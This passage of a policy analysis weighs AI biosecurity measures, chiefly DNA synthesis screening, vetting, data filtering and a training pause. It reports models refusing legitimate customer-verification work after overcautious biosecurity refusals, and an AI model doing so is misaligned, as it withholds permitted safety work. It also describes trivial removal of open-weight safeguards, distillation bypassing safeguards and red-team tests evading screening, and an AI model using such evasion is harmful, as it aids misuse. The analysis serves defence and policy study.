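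OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in August 2025, in its system card for GPT-5. Under its special access programme for life-science research, vetted customers in fields such as biodefence get fuller answers to dual-use questions, while OpenAI continues to block help with weapons. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent covers AlphaFold 3, a design tool. Academics can request its weights for non-commercial use, and Google DeepMind decides on each request, though the company's terms probably protect its business at least as much as they protect the public. Guerra, of RAND, cites human genome databases as an older precedent. Researchers can use them after an approval process that protects the privacy of the people in them.

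Vetting works best against outsiders, but some of the risk comes from people who would pass it. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender was a respected scientist at an army laboratory, and any programme that checked institutions would have approved him. In Righetti's calculation, most of the risk without AI comes from people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the same people a vetted programme is meant to serve. Stored records might deter some attackers with approved access, or help investigators afterwards, but vetting alone would not stop them.

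Many customers do not want an AI company to keep their data. The platform in Anthropic's first misuse case hid its traffic by using a service that stored nothing. Yet Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until it can offer a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls. That system may satisfy both Anthropic and its customers, but the records would be less useful for investigating a customer who controls them.

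Unutmaz objects to the principle of one company deciding what questions people may ask, which he calls a "nightmare scenario". His objection is stronger because Anthropic does biology itself, so it could end up vetting its competitors. In June it announced plans to run its own early-stage drug programmes, and it has since confirmed that it has a laboratory, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. An independent body or Anthropic's existing government partner could make those decisions with less conflict of interest.

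Governments can also restrict a hosted model directly. On 12 June 2026, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government issued an export control order over national security concerns, and Anthropic abruptly disabled both models. Some users had regained access to Fable 5 by 1 July. The order shows that a government can force a model's withdrawal almost at once when one company runs every copy.

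### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, or filter its answers. The only safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse.

Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and Guerra believes many capable actors could do it. She hopes developers will find safeguards that survive tampering, but says it is unclear whether they ever will. The evaluation did not measure how much the models help someone doing lab work.

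Reflection's Beam, released in November 2026, is an example of careful open-weight development. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over all kinds of harm, and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says this refusal rate is the highest among comparable open-weight models. But both figures are for the model as released, before anyone has tampered with it.

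The more important part of Reflection's justification was its finding that Beam gave novices no more help than Kimi K3, which people could already download. Nobody can take back the downloaded copies of Kimi K3, so later developers can use the same argument to release any model that gives no more help than it does, and the least cautious developer decides when that level of help goes up.

How long a restriction on a closed model stays useful depends on how soon an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in general ability. The lag in biology could be longer if open-weight developers leave out dangerous material, or if the most advanced biology depends on data that only the largest companies have. It could also be shorter, because a fairly small model can do well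 in biology with good training data.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, keeps the lag behind frontier models short. Anthropic says that it has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. In its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied conversations contained little biology, because general reasoning carries over, while safeguards do not. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of copying, but if the finding is right, even a perfect biology filter on Claude would not stop some of its biological ability from reaching other models.

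### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If nobody can add a filter after release, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text relevant to biological threats from the training data and training language models from scratch on the rest. Removing this text did not hurt the models' performance on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training.

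This is the most promising result so far for open-weight models, with two reservations. The models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, while Beam has about 70 times as many. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, which nobody wants to remove.

Anthropic also removed some data before training Opus 4.6, which somewhat lowered the model's scores on dangerous tasks. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this through further training.

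The evidence is worse for specialised design tools. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black conclude in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that leaving out data is an increasingly brittle safeguard on its own, because coding agents now make it easier for people without training in biology to restore what the developer left out of an open tool. They judge that the tool they studied probably still poses little risk, since other public tools already perform better, but they would worry about more capable tools with the same protection. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological design tools before release, but developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of these tools.

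Righetti and colleagues would rather protect the data. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021, while the protein structures it learned from took about $12 billion of laboratory work. If dangerous abilities also depend on expensive data, controlling access to new data on the most worrying viruses could slow every developer, including those who ignore a pause. They are not certain that data is the bottleneck for every such ability. They also recommend vetted access to the most powerful design tools and mandatory DNA screening, which a coding agent cannot rewrite.

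### What a short lag means for a pause

If the lag in biology is anything like four months, filters and vetting on closed models delay an ability's spread by about that long. Four months is enough to fix a weakness or warn DNA suppliers, but not to pass a law. The Senate bill on screening had been stuck for longer than that when Panjabi complained about it in October. The premise that filters and release restrictions cannot hold back the added help for long is therefore well supported. The filters on the best-protected models mostly work against novices, but they fail as a long-term defence because similar abilities soon become available without filters.

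This strengthens the argument for acting before an ability exists. Once a frontier developer has trained a model, a comparable open-weight model tends to follow, and the developer's own precautions have little effect on how soon.

But the same lag weakens a pause that binds only the leading companies. Suppose they stop training for two years, and open-weight developers are four months behind. If the open-weight developers can continue without the leaders, their models improve as they would have anyway, and the pause prevents only the uplift that people would have got from the closed models despite their filters. If the open-weight developers depend entirely on copying the leaders, they catch up after four months and then stop improving. At the end of the two years, the best downloadable model is 20 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

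The truth is presumably somewhere between these cases. The evidence of distillation suggests that the leaders' progress speeds up the others, but nobody has measured by how much. The size of this effect is one of the more useful things to find out about a pause, because it determines whether stopping a handful of companies would slow everyone down or mainly change who is in the lead.

A narrower rule would let companies continue training but forbid them to publish the weights of models above a certain level of biological ability. The closed-weights requirement in the forecasters' survey would have imposed a similar restriction on frontier models. Such a rule would be easier to check than a pause, because publication is visible to everyone, while training can be done in secret. It would deprive researchers of the open models that RAND considers a central part of the AI ecosystem. It would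 also need to cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, and one government that declined to join could undo much of its effect.

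## Screening DNA orders

Nobody can filter the answers of a model that people have downloaded, but a person who wants to make a virus still needs physical material, such as DNA made to order by a company. Screening those orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a library book.

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence as a string of letters in a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments. Almost all orders are harmless, and some legitimate work needs sequences from dangerous pathogens.

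Someone who wants to copy a known virus needs either a sample of it or its genetic material. Samples can be very hard to get. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature and only two laboratories officially keep it, but its sequence is public. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic DNA and RNA as the only openly sold laboratory supplies that scientists can use to create a pathogen without a live culture.

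Scientists first built a virus, poliovirus, from synthetic DNA in 2002, when the DNA cost more than $10 per letter. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, so a 1,000-letter gene that cost $10,000 then would cost less than $10 now. The paper also reports that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

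A novice who can buy cheap DNA still has to do the laboratory work, which most novices in Active Site's trial failed at. The researchers supplied the materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could get past screening. A real novice would have to get past screening and then complete the laboratory work.

### How a company checks an order

Companies began to check orders voluntarily in the 2000s. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists this sale among the events that prompted the industry to act. Several of the largest companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol.

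Software compares each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the order normally goes ahead. If something matches, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate need for the sequence, then decide whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents.

When a customer opens an account, the company does basic checks, such as looking for the name on watchlists and confirming that the email address belongs to the institution. After a sequence match, staff also search for the customer's publications and patents, and may ask for proof of a grant or a biosafety approval. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, under the consortium's protocol members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies doing legitimate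 research.

Many matches are false alarms, partly because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. Screeners can reduce false alarms by ignoring sequences that also occur in safe organisms. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* estimates that software flags about 5% of orders and that a single flag can take several hours to review. At that rate, a company that received 100,000 orders a year would have 5,000 to review. If each review took two hours, the total would be 10,000 hours, or full-time work for five or six people.

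A DNA company can vet its customers much more easily than an AI developer can vet its users. It has each customer's name, institution and delivery address, and it can hold an order until the customer answers its questions. An AI developer usually doesn't know who is using its chatbot, and Anthropic concluded that its classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent.

### Tests of the screening

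In the most alarming test, from 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers linked to MIT, ordered parts of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the order. The researchers had the FBI's approval and were deliberately trying to evade the checks, so the result doesn't measure how often companies fill careless orders. It also doesn't show that a novice could have made a virus from what arrived. But it is strong evidence that screening in 2024 would not reliably stop a customer who had thought about how to avoid it.

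In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and their partners, including DNA companies and makers of screening software, published a study in *Science* of whether AI could help people evade screening. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern and checked whether screening software still recognised the corresponding DNA sequences. The tools differed widely, and the weakest missed most of the redesigned sequences. After the makers updated the software, the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

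The researchers ran the whole test on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the companies sent out the fixes before the paper appeared, and argues that screening software needs constant maintenance. Maintenance is a burden, but it is at least possible, whereas developers cannot fix a model once others have downloaded it.

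In November 2026, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported another improvement, a new algorithm that caught every disguised toxin sequence in a test set with no false alarms, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. A perfect score on the researchers' own test set probably overstates how well the tool would do on millions of real orders. The researchers have given the data to international bodies that write screening standards, so others can use it to test their tools.

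These experiments used different tasks, so nobody can combine their results into one detection rate. In 2023, *Safety by design* found no widely available benchmark that screening software had to meet. The American policy of November 2026 makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, responsible for testing software and suppliers.

Like an output filter, screening can be useful even if it misses many dangerous orders, because each order is another chance to notice the project. If a company's checks caught half of such orders, independently of each other, a project that needed five would set off at least one alert about 97% of the time. The checks are unlikely to be independent, however, since whatever gets one order through will probably work for the next. The alert also has to reach somebody who will act on it. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis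 industry* argues for a legal safe harbour for companies that share information. Without such sharing, a customer whom one company refuses can try another.

### Who screens

There is no firm figure for the share of the market that screens today. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that a majority of companies belong to the IGSC, but membership is voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The share of companies that screen also differs from the share of orders screened, since the largest companies presumably fill most orders.

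By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Presumably neither target has been met yet.

They also aim to keep would-be attackers from working out which companies might let an order through. If nine companies in ten would catch a dangerous order, an attacker choosing at random would face a 90% chance of getting caught, but one who knew which company would miss it would face almost none. Testers therefore have a good reason not to publish results by company, although withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the system works.

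Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are a growing part of the problem because no supplier sees what customers make on them. US guidance from 2023 recommended that manufacturers build screening of each sequence into the machines and verify their customers. The November 2026 policy requires new machines bought with federal research money to block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. For machines already sold, it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

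### What it costs

The most useful published costs are per order and per customer. The table gives figures that Acelas and colleagues cite or measured themselves. The figures in pounds are for gene-length orders.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Comparing the sequence, averaged over all orders | £0.10 |
| Checking the customer, averaged over all orders | £0.95 |
| Comparing the sequence, per flagged order | £0.53 |
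| Checking the customer, per flagged order | £73 |
| Researching one customer by hand | $14.04 |
| Researching one customer with AI help | $1.18 |

The £73 and $14 figures differ partly because the second leaves out any further correspondence with the customer.

Staff make up most of the cost of screening, and the average cost per order depends heavily on how many orders they have to review. An average of £0.95 per order is consistent with a cost of £73 per customer check if about one order in 77 needs a check. If 5% of orders need one, as *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* suggests, the average would be £3.65. A company with 100,000 orders a year would pay about £95,000 at the lower average and £365,000 at the higher.

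Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of what screening costs the industry each year, or what it would cost if every company screened its orders. If customers worldwide placed ten million gene-length orders a year (an invented number), screening them all would cost roughly £10 million to £40 million, based on the figures above.

Companies disagree about how much the cost of screening matters. In interviews reported in *Screening State of Play*, three providers with their own databases did not think screening was too costly, while the other established IGSC members noticed the cost, mostly in staff time. Many of those members still thought it reasonable compared with the cost of producing something dangerous. But screening doesn't get cheaper as fast as DNA does, so it takes up a growing share of a company's costs. A company that screens carefully can therefore lose customers to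 one that does not, which is why many companies that already screen want the law to require it of everyone.

AI could reduce the cost of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, and asked them to confirm each researcher's employer, check sanctions lists and find relevant past work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 90.2% of the checks and two human experts on 89.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. A person still made the decision on each order, and the $1.18 cost includes that person's time.

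The trial was small, and the experts were two of the paper's authors. It also does not show how often either method would catch a real attacker, since nobody in the sample was one. The researchers left out several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they kept refusing the task on biosecurity grounds. An AI developer that makes its model refuse anything to do with dangerous sequences may therefore be hindering a cheaper safeguard.

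### The law at the end of 2026

In July 2026, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA providers to screen their customers. The United States has since come closest to such a requirement, though it did so by attaching conditions to research funding.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers that want to sell to them | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
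| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Ministers considering a law |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody | Some large companies screen as IGSC members |

American policy has moved slowly. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal life-science funding (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, U.S. health department). The framework was to start in April 2025 and become stricter in October 2026.

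On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August without a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the delay for leaving companies unsure which standards applied. The confusion lasted more than a year. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the stricter stage of the old framework was due on 13 October, but the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to follow it.

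The replacement for the 2024 framework came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, anyone who takes federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. Violators can immediately lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

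The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, since one system is less trouble than two, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A funding rule is least likely to directly reach lone individuals, the customers who worry people most.

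Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays interviews from *Science* in which Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but found some of its key terms vague. He hoped it would push suppliers to screen all their customers.

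Congress could close the gap in coverage. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen orders, and would test the screening through audits and attempts to get past it. The House also has a bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would benefit without paying for the screening, but the manufacturers' leaders supported the law even though their companies would have to pay.

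Even with that support, NTI was already aiming in mid-November to get a law passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the final version to give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules. On that timetable, the rules would not appear before 2028.

The European proposal is broader than the American policy because it does not depend on funding. It would let member states fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. The British government has so far only issued advice, but The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering amending existing laws to require suppliers to verify their customers and report warning signs.

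China has about 34% of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. BGI and Tsingke, two of its major companies, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules would also influence foreign suppliers, because the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and those suppliers want American customers. They think a binding American requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Mistrust between the two governments makes it harder for Chinese and American companies to warn each other about suspicious customers.

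The Forecasting Research Institute's optimistic estimate for safeguards assumed mandatory screening in major economies. No major economy has that yet.

### Which attackers it would stop

Screening is well suited to one threat, an untrained person who wants to copy a known virus but cannot get a sample. In the hypothetical five-stage attempt, models from 2025 raised the overall chance of success from about 0.26% to 0.9%, assuming a 40% chance of getting the materials. If screening cut that 40% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.22%, slightly below the chance without AI. Screening would not have to be perfect to cancel the whole gain, but it would have to stop three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have got the materials. The 2024 test gives little confidence that it could have done so then.

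Customer screening also becomes more useful as AI improves. In Righetti's calculation, a much more capable AI system would shift most of the risk from people with doctorates in laboratory biology to other science graduates. People with these doctorates often work at institutions that would pass a customer check, while other graduates are more likely to have no laboratory or relevant publications to show a reviewer.

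Anyone with another source of material can avoid screening. A state can make its own DNA, and many laboratories already hold dangerous organisms. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, the researcher's group probably had the virus already. People also steal and smuggle samples. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and that the authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

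Some biological weapons can be made without ordering DNA. The contamination of Oregon salad bars, Aum Shinrikyo's attempts and the 2001 anthrax letters all involved organisms found in nature, so screening would have prevented none of the best-documented attempts before AI. Those organisms do not cause pandemics, though, and a pandemic is the main reason for considering a pause. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

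New designs are the hardest to screen for. A list can contain only sequences already recognised as dangerous, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents increasingly often. Regulators want software that judges what a sequence would do instead of what it resembles, but even specialists find that difficult to predict. If the software doesn't flag an order, nobody looks more closely at the customer either, which leaves only the basic account check and a record of the order that might help investigators find the buyer afterwards.

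## A pause compared with the cheaper measures

Screening works worst against newly designed pathogens, and developers' threshold decisions suggest that a pause could still delay AI help with these. A pause might therefore address a risk that the other measures leave. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger it would prevent and how much of AI's benefit it would delay.

### What a pause would reach

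A halt in training would leave every existing model in use. Someone who wanted to copy a known virus would still have the help available now, and would probably learn to use it better.

The halt would also bind only the developers who take part, and open-weight developers are only about four months behind the leaders. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), warns that a pause could push the work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. It also warns that if governments exempt national security, AI work may move from companies to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. This second risk is more serious for biology because state programmes already have the staff and laboratories to use a better model, so the exemption would favour some of the users best able to make a weapon.

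Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. These inspections would have little chance of finding a small specialised model, yet small models are behind much of the recent progress in biological design. According to the bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks, the share of designed proteins that attach to their intended target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. A pause defined by the size of a training run would not cover these tools. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends filters for the tools, but these would not restrict the many tools that people can download.

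The pause would cover general models that can do a specialist's work, or operate specialist tools, for people who cannot do so themselves. Guerra's team at RAND has been studying how much AI agents reduce the expertise needed for such work, and she told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers the easy design of novel organisms well beyond the most advanced AI, though perhaps closer than it seems. Specialised tools cannot yet do this either. In the Stanford work on viruses that infect bacteria, only about 5% of the designs were viable, and those all closely resembled a known virus. A pause could therefore still come before AI can be used to design new pathogens. If specialised tools make that possible first, a pause on general models would only limit how many people can use the result.

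Bostrom thinks a pause improves safety most when a system exists but its developer has not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. He also fears that people who live through a premature pause will see it as pointless and refuse a later one. A halt just before deployment is closer to a release restriction than to a pause as defined here. It would have one advantage for biology, since testers could measure the uplift the model provides. But training the model creates two risks that not training it would avoid: thieves can steal it, and rivals can train on the answers of any version that its developer serves to customers.

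Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause. Bostrom warns that developers could then make a sudden leap when it ends. Such a leap would deliver several generations of marginal biological uplift at once, and defenders would have less time to adapt to each.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's paper contains the most explicit estimate of the cost of delay, although it concerns superintelligence and not biological weapons. He counts only the interests of people alive today, of whom 170,000 die every day. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as

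(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching while research makes the system safer. If research halves the risk every year, his simplest formula gives a wait of about two and a half years for an initial risk of 20% and no wait for 1%. Most of his more elaborate versions also give waits between a few months and a few years.

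However, the formula overstates the harm of short delays. It gets an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, so the formula gives about three times the actual number of deaths for a one-year delay.

Biological attacks hardly change Bostrom's result unless they are enormous. Righetti's worst scenario has 52,000 expected deaths a year, which is less than 0.1% of 62 million. Bostrom considers that near-superintelligent systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to wait less, because people stay exposed until better AI can protect them. That reasoning applies once the ability exists, but he does not model the case that matters most here, in which a halt prevents the ability from arising.

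His choice to count only living people matters just as much. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's survival. His 2003 work showed that very long delays can be right for someone who gives weight to future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

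Economists have built similar models, which Bostrom summarises. Charles Jones (2024) asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the danger in the short run, because richer societies spend more on safety. Damon Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational. All three ask how much extinction risk to accept, so none estimates the losses from a two-year halt.

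A rough estimate of the lives lost to a halt should count only what the next models would add, since doctors and scientists would keep the present ones. If the added medical progress would prevent one death in a thousand, a year's delay would mean about 62,000 more deaths. If it would prevent one in 100,000, the figure is about 620. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Even if the benefits come slowly, a two-year halt could still delay them by two years, unless trials are the limiting step and promising drugs are already waiting for them.

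The cost in lost growth is equally uncertain. World output is over $100 trillion a year. If each year of new models would add 0.2 percentage points to growth (an invented figure), a halt would cost about $200 billion in its first year and $400 billion in its second.

### Whether the cures or the dangers come first

People who want faster AI often answer that it will protect against epidemics sooner than it helps anyone start one. The bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks agrees, arguing that nuclear fission produced a bomb before it produced power plants, but AI tools for biology are "on track to deliver cures before harms", and drugs designed for a single patient have already reached clinics. The best evidence for this view is the rising success rate of protein designs. But the bioengineer notes that this also lets smaller teams alter a virus, so the evidence does not show which use will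 come first.

Some institutions also argue for speed. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, made AI a technology priority after a public meeting in June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Commission wants the United States to invest in AI for detecting outbreaks, developing vaccines and treatments, and tracing an attack to its source. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, in its June 2026 action plan, similarly calls on societies to build resilience faster than AI raises the risk, and that its Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness. OpenAI has a commercial interest in any argument against slowing down.

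Dickens replies that whether attack or defence is easier does not matter for the very worst pathogens, because nobody can make them yet, just as nobody in 1900 could have caused a nuclear winter. Any science that makes them possible raises the risk from zero. Over a whole century the total risk might be no higher with AI, since AI scientists might be more careful than human ones. But AI would shorten the time between when leading scientists foresee a dangerous technology and when anyone can use it, which is the time governments would have to act.

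This argument is persuasive about extinction, but it does not apply to ordinary epidemics. People could already cause those without AI, so the balance between attack and defence matters a great deal. Some evidence on that balance also supports Dickens's side. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of RAND research, biology now favours the attacker, and defenders' one advantage, better access to money and tools, could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. Even Bostrom, who wants to move quickly towards superintelligence, thinks that if death rates change dramatically just before it arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall.

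Speed of discovery is only part of the defence. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, a record, and most of that time went on testing and manufacturing. An attacker does not need clinical trials, so the evidence favours Dickens's view for the next few years, although an attacker must also get through the laboratory work that most novices failed to complete in the Active Site trial.

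It is still unclear whether a halt would help. It would slow the defences that depend on better models, such as AI-designed vaccines, but give more time to build the others, many of which are already known. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say that public-health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has started to spread, and recommend more wastewater testing, air sampling and genetic sequencing, alongside AI. Laws, laboratories and stockpiles also take time to put in place. The American rules on DNA screening that NTI wants could not appear before 2028. A two-year halt that started in early 2027 might give them some months to take effect before training resumed, but only if Congress passed the law on time.

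Developers could get part of this benefit without a pause by giving vetted defenders a new model before everyone else. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, which limits the head start to much less than the eleven months the fastest vaccines took.

### What defence costs

RAND's strategy (August 2026) has nine measures, none of which is a halt in training. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and managed access. One expands screening of products that could be used to make a weapon and of the customers who order them. Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The last three are early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak, all of which RAND counts as deterrents.

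There are so many measures because each one fails against some people. Guerra does not expect even closed models to be tamper-proof, and says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that people should assume any single measure can be bypassed.

Some detection would come from combining weak signals. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes how someone might question several AI models, approach several DNA companies and buy supplies from different sellers. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only a body that saw all of it would recognise the pattern. Nobody can build that system alone, and it would require companies to share information about customers, nearly all of whom are innocent.

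RAND's announcement gives no cost for the strategy, but it says that some of the safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A pause has both weaknesses too, so neither is a reason to prefer a pause. But a country that screens its own DNA suppliers closes off those suppliers whatever other countries do, while a country that halts its own AI developers may mostly give the lead to developers elsewhere.

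In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, which reproduces the official description, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, so the lab's actual budget is probably well below £300 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, also reports a separate 65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, which brings the public total to £165 million.

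That is about $220 million at the exchange rate in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure close to what American regulators use, the whole public programme needs to prevent 22 expected deaths anywhere in the world to be worth its cost.

Buildings cost more and take longer. In June 2025 the British government announced £1 billion for a new National Biosecurity Centre (Defra, *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*, 2025), which is due to open in the 2033–34 financial year (Ngày Nay, *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*, a Vietnamese news report). At the same $10 million per death prevented, the centre would have to prevent about 135 deaths to justify that spending. It will work mainly on animal diseases, so most of its value does not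 depend on anyone attempting an attack.

### Pricing the risk that remains

The forecasts allow an estimate of the dollar value a pause could add to these measures. The experts' median forecasts implied at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year if AI matched top virologists on a test. Valuing each death at $10 million gives at least $12 billion a year.

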